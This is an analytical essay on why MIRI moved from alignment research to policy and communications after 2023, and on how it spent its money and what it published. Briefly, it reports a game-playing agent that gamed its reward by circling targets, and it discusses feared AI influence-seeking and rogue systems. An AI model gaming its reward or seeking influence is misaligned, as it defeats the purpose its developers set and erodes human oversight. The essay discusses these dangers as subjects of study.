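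MIRI made a similar argument about a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment. Somebody would have to find the few experts who could recognise a fatal flaw in a plan, among many people with reasons to oversell their own ideas. Those experts would then need the power to reject every proposal, perhaps for a long time.

MIRI also pointed to OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and admitted that its current techniques would not work on systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations. Jan Leike, its former leader, accused the company of giving the team too few resources. The episode is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it does not show that the team's technical approach was wrong.

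MIRI's low opinion of other research deserves some caution, since its own main programme had recently failed and it had not published an explanation. However, Christiano, who rejected much of *AGI Ruin*, agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties and that few researchers focused on them.

A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 announcement drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them sharing the same basic assumptions, and considered their failure poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who searched for the ether for decades because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein replaced that idea with special relativity. A similar advance, the commenter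 thought, could solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

This commenter and Soares both think that people could solve alignment and that too few are trying. They differ on whether more people are likely to start, since Soares expected most researchers to recognise the hard problems only when it was too late.

### "Hard" and "not in time"

If true, MIRI's claims about goals and second attempts show that alignment is hard, however far away AGI is. To conclude that researchers will not succeed in time, MIRI also has to show that AGI is near and that research is moving too slowly or in the wrong direction. The lack of a second attempt does affect the deadline, because researchers would need a solution before the first dangerous system exists.

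The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how long the research would take, for which MIRI offered no calculation. MIRI wrote that alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers", and that the world was extremely unlikely to have that long. At 25 years per generation, two generations would be 50 years, and only one person is known to have given an answer that long in the 2023 poll (52 years). Someone could accept everything MIRI says about training and still think that a determined effort would take fifteen years.

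MIRI's staff were not equally pessimistic. *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, but attributes this figure only to MIRI's research leadership. In a discussion under the 2024 announcement, someone replying for MIRI noted that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not simply called alignment extremely difficult, and that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Yet Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

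Yudkowsky had expressed his pessimism most starkly in April 2022, in a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was real. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises him as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan, so people should try to raise the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to the log odds. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep making such improvements without deceiving themselves about the likely result.

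The reply accepted these premises for the sake of argument but objected that talk of dying was demotivating. A reader of the 2024 announcement similarly complained that MIRI had discouraged young people who might have worked on the problem. If so, MIRI's pessimism may have helped keep the number of researchers low. Another reader answered that discouraging them would be right if no solution was attainable.

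### Predictions and overconfidence

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that MIRI's theory was almost impossible to check. In a 2024 comment on MIRI's communications strategy, he wrote that several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, whereas he put it below 20%. If MIRI understood AI well enough to be so confident, he argued, it should be able to make new predictions about what would happen before the disaster. He knew of no major ones that had come true in twenty years. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares had published that year. They had expected the book to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, but found that it was not.

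Barnett reported that Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Commenters disagreed over whether this was reasonable. One pointed out that an astronomer who knows an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also say where it will appear before then. Another agreed that this is usually true, but cited Leonardo da Vinci, who foresaw human flight because birds could fly, long before anyone could say how an aircraft would work. A correct theory should usually predict some of the intermediate steps, though it need not predict all of them.

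Soares had addressed the problem in a 2022 footnote, where he said in advance that he would not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment was easy. He admitted that his theory had the "inconvenient property" that people who doubted it would probably keep doubting it until it was too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify those levels, and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them.

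Barnett's objection is strongest against the sharp left turn, which by definition happens late. It is much weaker against the claim that AGI is near, since anyone can compare that claim with AI's yearly progress. Experiments can also test whether training produces unintended goals. But a result from a weaker system counts against MIRI's conclusion only if MIRI agreed beforehand that it would, and Soares lists few such results in his footnote.

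A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy also criticized its record, saying that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, had mocked neural networks, and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. The commenter was surprised by how easily developers had made language models that mostly do what people ask. If this account is right, it gives some reason to discount MIRI's views on how AI systems will develop.

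Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, responded under its 2024 announcement that MIRI was probably overconfident that alignment was extremely difficult. He wrote that it had earlier been overconfident that it could quickly build advanced AI and align it, and he doubted that anyone could be so certain this far ahead. He still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded at about 50% as well, for a total of roughly 75%. He thought this more than enough to justify something like a pause.

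Dai's practical worry was that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research made progress in the next few years, or merely appeared to. One reader replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that if it turned out to be wrong, people should trust it less on other subjects too. The person answering for MIRI agreed, and added that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers would not solve alignment in time. Policymakers did not have to accept MIRI's full view, however. It was easier to show them that alignment was unsolved, and that many leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failure, than to convince them that a solution was generations away.

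Dai's argument is a good reason to doubt the 90% figure. It is a much less effective objection to the weaker claim that researchers may well run out of time, which his own estimates also support.

### Evidence from existing AI systems

The everyday behaviour of language models is still the simplest evidence that alignment is tractable. Developers have trained them to follow instructions fairly reliably, which suggests that training can produce roughly the intended behaviour, at least in familiar conditions. MIRI replies, as Soares did in 2022, that systems will do better and better on such measures until the sharp left turn. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) thought that each side had a point, and agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect severe misalignment unless somebody makes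 a technical breakthrough. His view supports MIRI's claim about goals but doesn't settle how soon a breakthrough might come.

Training has also produced behaviour that nobody intended. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to drive in circles and hit the same few targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

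This result supports MIRI's premise that training may not produce the intended goals. But the failure was mainly one of outer alignment, because the developers had rewarded the wrong thing, and MIRI worries more about inner alignment. The experiment also gives some support to Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, since researchers could see the failure in a system that posed no threat to humanity.

Christiano had described a more serious version of the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). He feared that training would lead AI systems to pursue what people can easily measure instead of what they want, and that some systems might learn to seek influence. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he agreed that catastrophically dangerous AI could plausibly exist soon. So a prominent critic of *AGI Ruin* shared MIRI's concerns about AI systems' goals and about timing. If AGI is only a few years away,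 as MIRI thinks it may be, even a ten-year research effort would finish too late.

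## Why MIRI chose policy work in 2023

MIRI's leaders had thought that an international agreement to stop AI development would be extremely hard to reach and enforce, so losing hope in alignment research did not in itself give them a reason to take up policy. Until shortly before the change, they put much more hope in a technical solution, even though the research was going badly. In the January 2024 announcement, MIRI gave two reasons for changing its mind. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the "moderate success" of its communications had given it more hope of persuading people. It still thought the situation was bleak, but a little less so than a year earlier.

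### The public events of 2023

MIRI's list of evidence begins with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had persuaded some of its staff that AGI might need few new ideas. This gave MIRI reason to expect less from research, but it didn't show that governments would act. If AGI came sooner, there would also be less time for diplomacy, which is slow. The models supported the turn to policy only indirectly, by drawing public attention to AI.

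The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to make the public aware of extinction risk from AI, measured some of this attention. In December 2022 and April 2023, it asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. At least 80% of the people in each April survey knew of ChatGPT, and the Observatory thought news coverage of it might explain the rise.

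In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, and in March *TIME* published his article calling for a moratorium. The response to both pleasantly surprised MIRI, which gave no details about the interview but reported that the article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Traffic is poor evidence of agreement, since people also read articles that annoy or amuse them.

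Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that, according to friends, people outside the AI industry often reacted to the risk of extinction by suggesting that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it seemed saner to him than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. But in a note two days after publication, he said he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and expected everyone to die.

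In May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and public figures. MIRI saw this as part of a shift in the Overton window, the range of policies people can publicly propose without being dismissed. The statement is strong evidence that extinction risk had become a respectable subject, but much weaker evidence that a halt had become possible, because it asks for no particular policy and three of its signatories ran companies whose AI development a halt would stop.

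MIRI also thought that public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal. Both men did much of the early work on deep learning, so politicians were more likely to listen to them than to a small nonprofit like MIRI. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, relied on Hinton for two of his main points: that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that researchers design the learning algorithm without understanding the networks it produces.

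People can believe that AI is dangerous without supporting a halt to its development. Bengio came closer than most to supporting a halt when he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

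### How people reacted to the *TIME* article

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested the effect of Yudkowsky's article on 50 American adults, who answered the same questions before and after reading it. It repeated the test with six other articles and videos about AI risk, using a different group of 50 people for each. The first column of figures below is the share of people who gave AI more prominence as a possible cause of extinction afterwards.

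| Article or video | Awareness rose in | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in average concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Article in *The Economist* on stopping AI from "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
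| Fox News article on Hinton's warning | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates of the risk the most, but with so few people per item, a two-point lead could easily be chance. Russell and Marcus, who both argued for a pause, had about the same effect. The results suggest that Yudkowsky's much harsher message did not put ordinary readers off, though it was not clearly more persuasive. The Observatory measured only the immediate effect and relied on self-reports, and some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

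Respondents to the same surveys also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, Yudkowsky's article raised the average rating by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, as much as the CNN interview did. These ratings don't show which way people would vote. On average across the surveys, before hearing the case for concern, 22% of respondents definitely wanted the US government to impose a six-month pause if companies did not. Just after hearing it, 35% did.

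The article also came up at a White House press briefing. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that its correspondent Peter Doocy put Yudkowsky's prediction to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. She laughed at his delivery and repeated that the government had a "comprehensive process" for dealing with AI. Several others in the room laughed too, according to The Independent. An article could evidently bring the subject before the US government within days, but the government made no commitments.

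People who already worried about AI were divided. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter reported sending it to four friends with no connection to the field. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured drastically slowing development because experts took the possibility seriously. Another friend wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. A second commenter expected the article to fail and to make the field less credible to people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI, but later wrote that the reaction had been much bigger than expected and might bring more investment in alignment.

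The angriest dispute was over Yudkowsky's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. One commenter thought this might make sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Others replied that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what enforcing a serious treaty could require. Yudkowsky complained that critics had misread him as proposing nuclear first strikes.

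### The Senate forum

The latest event on MIRI's list was the United States Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Bourgon found this heartening, and MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted such interest.

Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) confirms that Schumer asked the question, but adds that the answers were "all over the place" and some people declined to answer. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also describes a clear divide over how serious the risks were. Bengio warned in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that AI progress was accelerating.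 Casado argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the greater threat was "AI Doomerism", which could lead to misguided regulation based on little or no data.

Bourgon asked for an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. Schumer's conclusions from the discussion, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), included federal support for alignment research, which MIRI had just made a lower priority, and guardrails against a race to the bottom, but not a halt. After a second forum that afternoon, on national security, he called for more investment in military AI to keep America in the lead.

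*2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) praised the forums as productive discussions between senators and experts. The forums are good evidence that senators would listen to people like Bourgon, but not that they would do what he asked. The December forum also came too late to have caused MIRI's decision. When MIRI announced Bourgon's appointment in October, it had already said that research was no longer its top priority.

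MIRI argued that laying the groundwork for a halt could be worthwhile even if politicians were not ready to act, because a major AI disaster that humanity survived might later make them want one. Later surveys give this argument some support. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who listed AI among their three likeliest causes of extinction was 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The rise from 12% in April 2023 to 15% a year later could be chance. The Observatory suspects that the latest increase came from faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems, though it calls its method rough. If it is right, events have probably done more than campaigns to change people's minds.

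### Comparing policy with research

MIRI wrote that its new strategy of policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

This does not quite settle what MIRI should do, because a small organisation can change the chances only slightly, and the likeliest plan to succeed may not be the one where extra work helps most. A simple model makes the difference clear. Let q be the chance of a long halt, a_L the chance that researchers solve alignment if there is a halt, and a_S the chance that they solve it in time without one. Then:

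chance of success = q·a_L + (1 − q)·a_S

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a halt (q) at 3%, the chance of success with a halt (a_L) at 50%, and the chance of success without one (a_S) at 2%. These numbers are illustrative, not MIRI's. The overall chance of success is then about 3.4%. Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.48 points, because in one more case out of a hundred, humanity has a 50% chance instead of a 2% chance. Raising a_S by one point adds 0.97 points, because it helps in all 97 cases out of a hundred in which there is no halt. Even for this pessimist, then, policy work is the better choice only if the same effort would raise q by at least about twice as many points as it would raise a_S.

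Now suppose an optimist agrees that q is 3%, but thinks that a_L is 80% and a_S is 50%.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 3.4% | 51% |
| Gain from one more point on q | 0.48 points | 0.30 points |
| Gain from one more point on a_S | 0.97 points | 0.97 points |
| How much further effort must move q for policy to win | About 2 times | About 3.2 times |

The optimist thinks alignment without a halt is 25 times as likely as the pessimist does, yet the required ratio rises only from about 2 to 3.2. Both should choose policy if a year of MIRI's work could move q five times as far as a_S, and research if it could move them equally far. The choice therefore depends much more on how far work can move q and a_S than on how hopeful someone is about alignment, unless they think a halt would hardly help. With a_L at 80% and a_S at 75%, work would have to move q about 19 times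 as far as a_S to justify choosing policy.

The model also shows why MIRI's comparison of plans is not enough to choose between them. In the pessimist's case, the chance of a halt followed by success is 1.5%, and the chance of success without a halt is 1.9%. Policy is the less likely route to success, but it would still be the better choice if effort moved q three times as far.

Pessimism about research still matters, because MIRI thought a solution was generations away and so expected another year of work to change a_S very little. In 2023, one article and a few interviews reached a large audience, which gave MIRI a reason to think q was easier to change than it had believed. But it published no estimate of how much its work could change either number, and public attention is several steps away from a treaty. The decision was reasonable on MIRI's assumptions, though there was little evidence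 for the most important one.

### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the overall choice, and MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but she thought its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people for empirical work.

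Thiergart proposed moving MIRI's research towards technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. Some of this work would be experimental, and some would use MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations to develop theoretical frameworks. She thought a priority for at least the next year or two should be working out how regulators could use measurements of AI systems in a scientifically sound way, and she wanted organisations outside the AI companies to help produce that knowledge.

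She also saw a greater need for strong technical arguments about why AI is risky and why precautions make sense, ideally backed by experiments, than for philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She thought the technical arguments should be addressed to governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and that MIRI was perhaps uniquely able to make them. She expected influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

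In the model's terms, Thiergart was partly arguing that the right kind of research is a good way to raise q. The Senate forum supports this argument. The experts there disagreed about the basic danger, and Senator Todd Young, one of the organisers, told reporters that Congress needed a way to measure different levels of risk, according to the Washington Examiner. Technical work was more likely than public campaigning to help with either the disagreement or the measurement.

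Her hope of influencing the companies is more doubtful. Bourgon told the Senate that soaring valuations gave the companies an almost insurmountable incentive to keep building more capable models, even when the risks were severe. He concluded that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that the government had to step in.

MIRI adopted part of her proposal. By May 2024 she was one of two contacts for its Technical Governance Team, according to *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI's letter to Senator Mitt Romney's office about a proposal of the same name. The team's work was close to what she had asked for in her dissent.

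### Other objections

Thiergart's point about comparative advantage also applies to MIRI's public campaigning. MIRI had mostly done technical research and outreach to technical audiences, and in 2013 it had left public outreach to more prestigious university centres. Because MIRI is a charity, US tax law limits its policy work, so it planned to cooperate with organisations that were freer to campaign. In the Observatory's tests, Russell and Marcus influenced the public about as much as Yudkowsky did.

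Comparative advantage depends on what an organisation gives up, and MIRI's leaders thought they were giving up little, because their main research programme had already failed and they expected other alignment research to come too late. MIRI was also willing to ask for a long halt, which more prestigious people had not done in the open letter or the statement on extinction risk.

Someone more hopeful about alignment research could argue that MIRI was giving up a great deal. The commenter who counted only 10 to 20 original attempts at alignment also worried about the general move towards policy and established research agendas. If so few people have tried, one more researcher with a new approach might raise a_S considerably. This is a good argument for funding new people, but less clearly one for MIRI to continue its research, since the commenter also suspected that the existing researchers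 shared the same mistaken assumptions.

Several commenters on the announcement asked why MIRI did not invest in human intelligence enhancement, since Soares and Yudkowsky wanted smarter humans to solve alignment. One argued that editing known gene variants in embryos could already raise IQ by about 30 points. Another thought enhancement would take decades or generations, far too long to compete with AI. The person answering for MIRI doubted that MIRI should work on this directly rather than encourage others to. If enhancement is slow, it mainly raises a_L, and in the pessimist's case raising a_L by a full point adds only 0.03 points to the chance of success. A halt would have to become much more likely before such work made much difference.

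Policy work can also do harm. Wei Dai worried that mistakes in a large campaign could discredit everyone who called for a pause, not just MIRI. Dai also suggested telling people that humans could not be trusted with the power an aligned superintelligence would give them. The person answering for MIRI feared that this would make governments worry about who controls AI and encourage them to race to build it first. Schumer called for more military AI hours after a discussion of doomsday, which suggests that governments can draw this conclusion without such prompting. MIRI's warnings could make a halt less likely if they mainly convinced governments that AI is powerful.

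Finally, some readers thought that MIRI's withdrawal from research would demoralise the people still doing it. The model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the withdrawal lowered the pessimist's a_S from 2% to 1.9%, MIRI would have to raise q by about 0.2 points to compensate. If it lowered the optimist's a_S from 50% to 49%, the required increase would be about 3.2 points, which would more than double q. The objection is much more serious for people who think alignment is going fairly well, provided that MIRI influences how many people work on it. The critics didn't estimate how many people MIRI had put off.

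One reader who also found the decision demoralising defended it, arguing that people should do what they think will work, and should not keep up an effort they consider hopeless to trick others into joining it. The reader planned to keep trying to prevent a catastrophe, and did not begrudge MIRI its years of serious effort. Even the reader who had complained most strongly saw one benefit in the fact that many people had stopped looking to Yudkowsky and MIRI for the solution. That could help the remaining researchers if MIRI's assumptions had partly caused the lack of progress.

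## How MIRI moved its staff, money and output

In 2025 MIRI spent almost as much as it had at the height of its alignment research, but on different staff and work. The change began with the leadership. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in October 2023. He had been MIRI's chief operating officer and had helped set up many of its systems and processes, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him. Soares, who had led MIRI through the failed research programme, became president and later did much of its public speaking.

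MIRI took a little longer to change how it described itself. In the statement he sent to the Senate at the end of November 2023, Bourgon still introduced it as a research nonprofit studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

### The new teams and the end of Agent Foundations

At the start of 2024 the communications team had two members: Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, who had joined full time in September 2023 to build a larger team. By the end of April she had hired Harlan Stewart and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Duleba stopped managing the team late in the year to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

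In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. Without those two, the team was about the same size as a year earlier. It grew slowly partly because MIRI wanted people who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared its view of the danger, and few candidates met all three conditions. MIRI hoped to relax the third once the team was larger, because it found explaining AI risk to a good writer easier than teaching good writing to someone who already agreed.

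Four members of the technical governance team signed *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, so the team had at least four people. The two new teams together had at least 11. MIRI's research team had been due to reach 20 in February 2020.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, and its members, including Scott Garrabrant, continued as independent researchers. According to MIRI's newsletter that month, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways.

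MIRI ended its best-known research programme less than six months after saying it would continue some alignment research. In December 2025 it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", which it did not describe, but its staff had shifted almost completely away from such work.

### Spending and donations

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to the status update it published at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024). The higher figure is for 2020 and is slightly more than the $7.4 million MIRI reported at the time.

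| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with MIRI's staff at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Reduced research while MIRI reconsidered its strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring and training the new teams |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Publishing and promoting the book |
| 2026 | $8 million (middle projection) | Further hiring and large public projects |

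MIRI's priorities are clearest in its 2026 budget, which projected $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, now mostly on governance. Outreach, which MIRI had mostly left to others in 2014, had become the largest item. MIRI warned that these projections were very uncertain and that total spending could exceed $10 million.

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund campaigning. It could put off finding out because it had large reserves from 2020 and 2021, and its investments did well in 2024. But its reserves fell from a projected $16 million at the end of 2024 to about $10 million a year later, and in December 2025 it held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million.

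MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was 57% of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched the first $1.6 million. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the individual donations. The new strategy therefore attracted new supporters and kept some of the old ones.

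Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor to complete the fundraiser, and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz had also co-founded Good Ventures, which paid for some of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled. All the donations plus the $10 million it had expected to hold come to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the spending rate projected for 2026. MIRI could now afford its plans, though nearly half of this money came from two donors.

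### What a charity may do in politics

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but in return MIRI may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, the law lets a charity choose a fixed limit instead. The charity may then spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending on lobbying, plus 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million in total.

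If this limit applied to MIRI, and all $7.1 million of its 2025 spending counted, it could have spent about $505,000 on lobbying that year, or 7% of its budget. It could have used at most a quarter of that, about $126,000, to urge the public to press legislators about a bill.

These limits are less restrictive than they seem, because lobbying here means taking a position on specific legislation. Explaining why superintelligence is dangerous does not count, and neither does advocating a treaty that no government has begun to negotiate. In 2024 MIRI could ask its supporters to vote with extinction risk in mind, so long as it did not favour a candidate. In 2026 it encouraged them to ask their representatives to support an international halt, which probably does not count as lobbying either, as long as there is no bill. The limits would matter most if MIRI began to succeed and Congress considered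 a bill to halt AI development. MIRI would then have to limit its support for the bill and depend more on allies with a different legal status.

### The communications strategy of May 2024

In MIRI's communications strategy, Duleba wrote that politicians usually form coalitions by trading concessions. MIRI feared that this would turn any law meant to prevent extinction into an ineffective compromise. It concluded that politicians would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

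MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff. It thought that reaching them directly was expensive and probably not enough, since some could not judge its claims for themselves. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially people with national security experience who were used to thinking carefully about risk. It did not expect to convince a large majority of the AI researchers whom governments recognise as experts, or think it had to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters.

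Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to highly technical people, who were its most committed supporters and the least likely to be swayed by a charismatic opposing campaign. MIRI thought only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window and save MIRI's credibility for when it was needed. She refused for three reasons. Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but spoke more mildly in public. Audiences were tired of ordinary political language and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. MIRI was also asking for something so drastic that only the full argument could justify it. Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings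 in the short term, but expected it to keep a reputation for honesty.

MIRI planned both "rock" content, such as books and websites, which should stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which responds to the news. Someone might first hear of MIRI on a talk show, look it up, read the book and then follow MIRI online, where regular posts would remind them of the subject. MIRI decided to begin with rock content, which it saw as the foundation for the rest and expected to be the most valuable over time.

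Duleba also said the team would not organise protests, because they did not suit its strengths, though some staff took part in them as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others were already doing this and MIRI thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities, it would be too late. The team also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. His limited time and energy were already holding MIRI back, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

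| Plan in May 2024 | What MIRI had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| New website for people unfamiliar with AI risk | Opened it in early 2025, after missing its 2024 launch dates |
| Short book for general readers | Published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 |
| Detailed online reference | Released a long online supplement to the book |
| More spokespeople besides Yudkowsky | Soares or Bourgon gave every talk and interview in its mid-2026 list of highlights |
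| Videos and possibly film | Made a short film for an advertising campaign |

MIRI had completed most of the list, though some items were late. The main departure from its original approach was that Yudkowsky co-wrote the book and gave many interviews about it, which must have raised his profile.

### A slow first year

MIRI published little in 2024. A reader who followed the links in its year-end update on LessWrong (MIRI, 2024) found two technical governance papers and four media pieces featuring Yudkowsky. A member of the communications team replied that the list was incomplete, but agreed that the public output had been "quite small". Hiring and training had taken up much of the year, and the team was also working on projects it could not yet announce.

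Another reason, according to Howe, was that MIRI's staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but not about how to explain them. Senior staff knew how clever readers in their own circle tended to misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had more experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's drafts would work, and by the spring Duleba considered this one of the main obstacles to publishing anything. She tested MIRI's ideas in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI, while Rogero tried services that measure reactions to short messages.

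The delay hurt MIRI, which thought it had little time. In 2023 journalists asked for more interviews, particularly with Yudkowsky, than MIRI could provide. By the time the new team was in place, demand had fallen. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had written, and Howe said that in 2025 they would deliberately risk the opposite mistake and publish before they were fully satisfied.

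### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, came out on 16 September 2025. It reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One reader there wondered how much this meant, given the book's few Amazon reviews. The lists rank weekly sales, so a high position can reflect a burst of early orders from existing supporters.

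In its December 2025 account of the book, MIRI wrote that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned, but did not say how many copies had sold. MIRI never expected to make money from it. By mid-2026 the book was on sale in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year.

MIRI acknowledged that some journalists recommended the book as essential while others dismissed it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and treated the truth of its central claim as the only question that mattered. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent. She objected that the authors had reached the same conclusions about neural networks as they once had about very different, hand-coded systems,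 and that AI trained on human writing might absorb human values. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complained about missing evidence.

MIRI did better at winning endorsements from outside the AI field. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and a retired three-star general all praised the book before publication. Its other admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. These endorsements are good evidence that a blunt message can appeal across political lines. They are weaker evidence of support for a halt, because people can recommend a book as important without accepting all of its conclusions.

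### AI StopWatch and advertising

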